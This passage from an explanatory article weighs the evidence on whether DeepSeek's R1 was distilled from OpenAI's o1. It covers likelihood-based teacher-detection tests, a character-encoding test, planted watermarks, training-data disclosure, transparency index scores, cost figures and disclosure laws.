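Raw likelihood picks B, because the student assigns a typical token of B's text a probability of about 50%, compared with about 33% for A's. But the reference also assigns B's text a higher probability, about 45% compared with 20% for A's, perhaps because B's text is plainly written. The increase from the reference to the student is larger for A's text, so the reference-based score picks A.

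Rawat and colleagues gave every candidate a few hundred mathematics questions from two public collections, cut the answers at 2,048 tokens so that length wouldn't reveal the teacher, and compared the scores. This comparison always produces a winner, even if no distillation took place. To decide whether any did, they checked whether the winner's margin over the runner-up (0.40 in the example) exceeded a threshold they had set using models whose history they knew.

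### Results on models with a known teacher

They first made their own students by fine-tuning four small models on the outputs of three teachers, using two sets of questions. They kept the 19 students whose mathematics improved. The score identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Raw likelihood never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first.

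They then tried seven public models that others had distilled from R1, six of them by DeepSeek. Using the score, they picked R1 out of ten candidates all seven times.

When they deleted R1's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell from 100% to zero. This seriously limits the test's usefulness in this dispute, because OpenAI's API returns only a summary of o1's traces. A model could have learned a good deal from o1's answers without this test detecting it.

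The threshold also generalizes poorly to new models. It gave the right verdict in 63 of 76 trials when only the student was new, but when the teacher was new it was right in 46, compared with an average of 38 for random guessing. In 5 of 19 cases where Rawat and colleagues had removed the true teacher from the candidates, the full detection test wrongly identified one of the others as the teacher.

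### What the test finds in R1

For R1, Rawat and colleagues used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a small base model from January 2024, as the reference. Among the candidates, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview (an Alibaba reasoning model from November 2024) ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues conclude that either may have influenced R1 or served as its teacher. o1's high rank is some evidence of influence, since the missing traces should lower its score.

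It is weaker evidence given the other candidates. Five of the nine (o3, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and two versions of Claude Opus) came out after R1, so R1 can't have been trained on their outputs. Of the remaining four, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models like R1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 are not. The test may partly be detecting that similarity.

GPT-4o was not a candidate, although it and other older OpenAI models wrote many of the ChatGPT answers on the web. If the web pages in V3-Base's training data really stop in July 2024, they could include GPT-4o's output but not o1's. If o1's output resembles GPT-4o's, incidental exposure to GPT-4o's output might raise o1's score.

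Rawat and colleagues' other test uses the fact that o1 and o3 write unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and signs. They take an answer from o1 and make a second copy in which a code replaces each such character, so that the bullet "•" becomes \u2022. They compare the model's loss on the two copies, again relative to the reference. A positive gap means that the model has adapted more to the original characters than to the codes.

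| Model tested | Reference | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four students distilled from o1 | The same model before distillation | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine Llama and Gemma controls | An earlier model in the family | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.321 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

R1's gap has a 95% interval of 0.746 to 1.141, based on 100 questions. Sampling error therefore doesn't account for the gap, but the interval doesn't show what caused it. The gap is also oddly large, at 13 to 16 times that of student models known to have learned from o1. Those models saw only 1,000 examples each, so if R1 trained on far more of o1's output, that might explain some of the difference.

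The distant reference seems a likelier explanation for much of the gap. For each student, the reference was the same model just before fine-tuning, so o1's output was the only thing that had changed. Between DeepSeek-MoE-16B and R1 nearly everything had. R1 has about 40 times as many parameters, trained on far more text, and splits text into tokens differently, which affects any loss averaged per token. It could have got better at mathematical symbols for all sorts of reasons. For gpt-oss-120b, swapping a near reference for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, raised the gap from 0.32 to 0.83. (Some of that rise may be real, because if gpt-oss-20b also learned from o1, using it as the reference would cancel part of the signal.)

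All nine controls used close relatives as references, so no control compared a model that nobody suspects of learning from o1 with a bad reference, one much older and smaller. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 0.937 is related to o1.

A poorly chosen reference model can also distort the ranking of teachers. For Llama students that had learned from gpt-oss-120b, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with a base model cut accuracy from 100% to zero. DeepSeek-MoE-16B is also a base model, but base models worked well as references for most of the public R1 students. V3-Base would be a more natural choice because DeepSeek built R1 from it, and it would isolate the later training stages that DeepSeek's published denial does not cover. Rawat and colleagues do not report a test that uses it.

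They acknowledge most of this, calling the R1 result "a preliminary exploration" and the character test "a cue rather than standalone evidence". In their experiments, they assume a single teacher and supervised fine-tuning as the last step, whereas DeepSeek describes several stages ending in reinforcement learning. They also don't know which model the score would identify if one model wrote the training data and another reworded it, as V3 did with R1-Zero's traces.

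One of the six researchers, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, and gifts from OpenAI, Ai2 and Apple supported the work. These ties are a reason to replicate the study, which the published code makes easier. OpenAI's involvement doesn't seem to have kept awkward results out of the paper.

### The same test on OpenAI's open models

The test gave an awkward result for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest among the candidates, while OpenAI's own o1 ranked low.

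Rawat and colleagues don't believe the test can show that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek, though this result would imply it if read the way DeepSeek's critics might read the R1 result. They point out that GPT-2 XL is a very poor reference, that o1's missing traces lower its score, and that R1 and QwQ may themselves carry o1's influence. R1's long reasoning may also explain the result. On one of the question sets, R1's answers averaged about 5,100 words including the reasoning, while o1's averaged about 840. R1's text will probably be much more predictable to any model that reasons at length than to GPT-2 XL, regardless of who trained that model.

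DeepSeek-MoE-16B is a better reference for R1 than GPT-2 XL is for gpt-oss. But the two cases differ only in degree, and nobody has measured how poor a reference can be before the ranking becomes uninformative.

### Marks planted in advance

A company that expects others to distil its model can put a statistical mark in the model's output and later check whether a rival's model shows the same mark. This is better than only looking for resemblances afterwards. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Before the company's model, the teacher, writes each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The company makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose green tokens. If the change is small, readers notice little, but a student model trained on the text also develops a slight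 preference for green tokens.

To test a suspect, the company measures the average probability g that the suspect gives to green tokens over n different contexts. A model that never trained on marked text should average γ, the green share of the vocabulary, which is 0.5 here. The chance of such a model scoring as high as g is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

If a suspect averages 52% over 1,000 contexts, p is 0.45 and the company can't conclude anything. If it averages 52% over 10,000 contexts, p is about 0.0003. A model that merely writes like the teacher should not favour tokens chosen with a secret key, so resemblance is no longer a problem.

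Xu and colleagues improve on older watermarks by favouring green tokens that a stand-in student model already considers likely, since the real student will learn those more easily. When the teacher model was equally accurate on school mathematics problems under both methods, theirs gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older one. Stronger watermarks still make the teacher's answers worse, and the signal weakens as the watermarked share of the training data falls. The student models they tested were also small, at about 3 billion parameters. Rawat and colleagues cite other research in which later training weakened or removed such watermarks.

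If OpenAI marked everything ChatGPT wrote, the marked answers would spread across the web, and a rival could train on them by accident. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like an attempt to extract the model. If OpenAI reserved a key for the accounts making those requests, a positive test would be good evidence that the answers they received ended up in the rival's training data, which account records alone can't show.

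It is probably too late to test R1 for a watermark, because OpenAI would have had to mark its models' output before anyone collected it, in 2024 or earlier. OpenAI has explored watermarking, but it is unclear whether GPT-4o's text carries a mark by default, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI has never said that it marked its text back then or kept a key, but if it did both, it could run the test today on the public copy of R1.

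## Does undisclosed training data undercut the claim to transparency?

Because DeepSeek has not published its training data, people have to guess from R1's writing style which models it learned from. But anyone can download R1's parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The *Nature* paper and its 83-page supplement describe the training stage by stage, with the hardware and running times, and the journal released the referees' reports. DeepSeek did not release the text that V3-Base learned from, V3's fine-tuning data, the 800,000 samples or the code that ran the training.

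How much the undisclosed training data matters depends on which conclusion a reader draws from the paper. Its admirers mostly conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers works, that R1's ability came from this method, and that R1 was cheap to build.

### Does the method work?

Secrecy does the least damage here, because other laboratories can test the method without DeepSeek's data, and several have done so successfully. Because they used different data, their results also show that the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to DeepSeek's.

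A well-funded laboratory could also repeat R1-Zero's training more closely by starting from the same V3-Base parameters, which DeepSeek released. DeepSeek's training run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly $200,000 at the rental price it assumes of $2 per chip-hour. The laboratory would need its own questions and training code, so its model probably wouldn't score exactly 77.9% on AIME.

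Many replications share a weakness with R1, because they start from Alibaba's Qwen models and Alibaba also keeps its training data secret. They show that the method works on base models that may already have been trained on plenty of model-written reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, made a more informative test possible in November 2025, when it released OLMo 3 together with its training data. Ai2 also released versions that it had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and their mathematics scores rose. The base model's data includes reasoning traces from other companies' models, so this doesn't test the method on a base model trained without any. But because the data is public, anyone can check what it contains and could train a new base model without those traces.

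### Did R1's ability come from the method?

This claim depends much more on the missing data, because only DeepSeek knows what text went into V3-Base and the later fine-tuning.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek's V3 report as saying that an internal version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples in V3's fine-tuning data. V3 then helped to produce the training data for the published R1. If one model's training data had included a rival's text, that text could have influenced the other model too.

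DeepSeek has also described its data sources in ways that seem to conflict. In the *Nature* supplement, it says V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books. But on a website policy page quoted by Stanford CRFM, it says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. Both statements could be true, for instance if DeepSeek licensed the e-books or used the proprietary datasets for other models, but a reader can't tell whether either explanation is right.

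*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* by a researcher in AI governance, puts opaque training data among its first complaints about DeepSeek's R1 paper. According to the commentary, the supplement gives the number of mathematics problems and the amount of code, but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raises copyright problems. The commentary compares this to reporting a chemical experiment "without revealing which reagents were used." The comparison is fair if the question is where R1's abilities came from, but less apt for the method, which other laboratories have made work with their own data.

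The commentary calls for developers to publish a datasheet, a standard set of answers about who made a dataset, how and for what purpose. If *Nature* had required one for every stage of training, DeepSeek would have had to describe the sources of its fine-tuning data, which its published denial doesn't address. DeepSeek would have filled in the datasheet itself, but the commentary also calls for independent auditing, which could test the answers.

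### Was R1 cheap?

The version of the paper in *Nature* gave a cost for R1 of $294,000. The figure is the number of chip-hours multiplied by $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3, including V3-Base | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to the $294,000. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. The line under Scientific American's headline says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, which is about 5% of that total.

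Even $5.9 million covers only the rental value of the chips, leaving out salaries, data and most of the experiments before the final runs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM spent about $10 million on a much smaller model, Granite 3 8B, including $4 million on data processing and only $2 million on the final pre-training run. IBM's proportions can't simply be applied to DeepSeek, since Writer, another US company, spent most of its money on computing.

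If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, its low cost figure would understate what it took to build its own. A set of answers as large as R1's 800,000 samples, roughly 4 billion tokens, would have cost about $40,000 at GPT-4o's list price in late 2024, $10 per million output tokens. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek bought such a set. But if it did, adding $40,000 to the figure would hardly correct it, because OpenAI had paid to build the model that wrote the answers.

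R1's price caused a stir because it seemed to show that a newcomer could reach the frontier for a few million dollars. If R1 needed large amounts of OpenAI's output, only a company with a stronger model to learn from could match that price. Incidental exposure to ChatGPT's output on the web would weaken the claim less, because any newcomer can collect the same pages, although the low price would still depend on someone else having built ChatGPT first.

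### What peer review added

*Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial that *Nature* published with the paper, argued that peer review is good for AI models. According to Scientific American, Lewis Tunstall, the referee from Hugging Face, called the paper "a very welcome precedent" and said that without a norm of sharing much of this process, it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. Huan Sun said that review helps verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other firms should submit to it.

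Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more. The January preprint had neither the $294,000 figure nor the denial about OpenAI's data, and OpenAI never published a comparable account of how it trained o1. But the referees didn't see the training data, so peer review supports the method more strongly than it supports DeepSeek's account of where its data came from.

### Do US laboratories disclose more?

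The Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, allows a direct comparison. It lists 100 pieces of information that a company could disclose about its flagship model and gives a point for each adequate disclosure. The researchers asked 23 companies to prepare a report, and seven did, including OpenAI, Google and IBM. For six others, including DeepSeek and Anthropic, the researchers compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and the scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

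The first 20 items cover how the company acquired and processed its training data, and the data's basic properties, such as size and languages.

| Company and model | Points on training data (of 20) | What earned them | Overall score (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 20 | Every item | 95 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 5 | Sources and purpose of synthetic data, processing methods and their purpose, data size | 32 |
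| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 5 | Web crawler, notice to users, sources and purpose of synthetic data, purpose of processing | 41 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | Acquisition methods, web crawler, notice to users | 46 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | Web crawler | 35 |

Of these companies, only IBM earned any points for naming the main public datasets it used, giving an outsider access to the data, or describing the data well enough for someone else to reassemble it. The average score across all 13 companies was 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly even though they release their models' parameters.

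OpenAI earned its one point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and telling website owners how to block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's one-sentence description of o3's data, which lists public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI doesn't say there whether other models wrote any of the data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says it generated some of Claude 4's data internally but declined to name the models involved. DeepSeek has therefore said more in public than either of its two main accusers about which models wrote its training data.

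A gap of two or three points means little, though. DeepSeek earned its point for processing methods with a general statement about removing spam, pornography, hate speech and similar material. Google listed deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering but got no point because, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. The difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI is harder to attribute to generous scoring, since OpenAI prepared its own report and DeepSeek didn't take part.

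DeepSeek earned 11 of the 34 indicators on the resources and methods behind a model, while OpenAI earned at most 3. OpenAI scored slightly higher overall because it did better on other subjects, such as risk testing and monitoring after release. Its overall score fell by 14 points from the previous edition. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes the general fall in scores as a loss of transparency, but some of the fall may reflect the new scoring, because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter.

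The biggest limitation for the dispute over R1 is that the scorers didn't check whether the disclosures were true. DeepSeek got its point for synthetic data sources by naming its own models, and would have got it even if it had also used OpenAI's without saying so. It earned another point, outside the first 20, for disclosing which models R1 derives from. That item covers distillation from a teacher model, so if OpenAI's accusation is right, DeepSeek's answer is incomplete and it shouldn't have received the point. The index is good evidence of how much companies disclose, but it can't settle whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

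It is also a snapshot of the companies' flagship models in May 2025. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both released several models since.

### Why laboratories keep their data secret

Google told the Stanford team that detailed disclosure would help attackers, who could plant harmful text in sources they knew Google used. That is a plausible reason not to list websites but a poor one for withholding the number of tokens a model learned from, for which Stanford CRFM records only the reply "We do not disclose this." Anthropic usually cited competition and intellectual property. This is believable because a good mixture of data is expensive to find and easy to copy, though Stanford CRFM shows Anthropic giving the same reason for withholding its carbon emissions.

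Wan and colleagues add the risk of copyright litigation, a reason for secrecy that few companies would volunteer. A list of sources helps potential plaintiffs start building a case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case that authors brought over pirated books. DeepSeek also has some legal exposure, because it acknowledged in a 2024 paper on an image-reading model that it had taken e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that indexes pirated copies. It has not named the source of V3-Base's e-books.

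DeepSeek would have these motives whether or not it had distilled anything. Since nearly every large lab withholds its training data, DeepSeek's silence is very weak evidence that it is hiding OpenAI's text in particular.

IBM shows that a US company can disclose far more about its training data. It has named its main public datasets, the firms it licenses data from, and the models that generated its synthetic data, including Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. IBM does not publish the data itself, but it gave an outside auditor, Schellman, access to it. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company has also published the recipe for GneissWeb, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens that supplies much of the language ability of its Granite models. IBM's incentives differ from OpenAI's or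 DeepSeek's, however, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may care more about the legal status of a model's data than users of a free chatbot do.

Even IBM's list doesn't show what the models that generated Granite's training data were themselves trained on. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data, and if OpenAI's models wrote some of it, they could have influenced Granite through Phi without IBM sending OpenAI a prompt.

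Ai2 goes further than IBM by releasing the data. Its fine-tuning data for an earlier model, OLMo 2, openly includes answers written by GPT-4o, the kind of fact that outsiders can't establish about R1. Ai2's example shows that full disclosure is technically possible for a capable model. It doesn't show that a commercial laboratory could do the same without any disadvantage, because Ai2 is a non-profit and its models are smaller than R1.

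### The charge of hypocrisy

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's complaint drew widespread schadenfreude on social media in January 2025, because OpenAI and its peers had almost certainly trained on other people's online data without permission. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023, and authors have sued too. The *Times* also reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training, despite YouTube's restrictions on such use.

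OpenAI argues that training on public material is fair use, a defence under US copyright law. It can also say that its customers accepted its terms when they opened accounts, whereas most of the writers whose work it used had no agreement with it. That difference matters legally but not much morally, because many of those writers would have refused if OpenAI had asked. News publishers also complain that ChatGPT is a competitor built from their work, so OpenAI can't easily claim to be the only one with this problem.

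So the charge somewhat weakens OpenAI's case for indignation, and it does more to weaken any suggestion that DeepSeek is unusually secretive. It doesn't weaken the factual claim, because whether people at DeepSeek harvested OpenAI's outputs in the autumn of 2024 doesn't depend on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

### What the law now requires

Disclosing training data is no longer entirely voluntary, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but their developers must still publish the summary. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, while older ones such as R1 have until August 2027.

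The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, in which a company must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate training data. An accurate summary for R1 would therefore have to disclose any distillation of the kind OpenAI alleges, in fine-tuning as well as pre-training. It would reveal much less about incidental exposure to OpenAI's outputs, because the section covers only data that a company generated or had others generate for it.

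California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, and to say whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. DeepSeek could truthfully answer just "yes" about synthetic data, since it already says that its own models wrote much of R1's fine-tuning data.

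Both laws rely on companies to describe their own data, as *Nature* did. The EU can at least fine a company that breaks its rules, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
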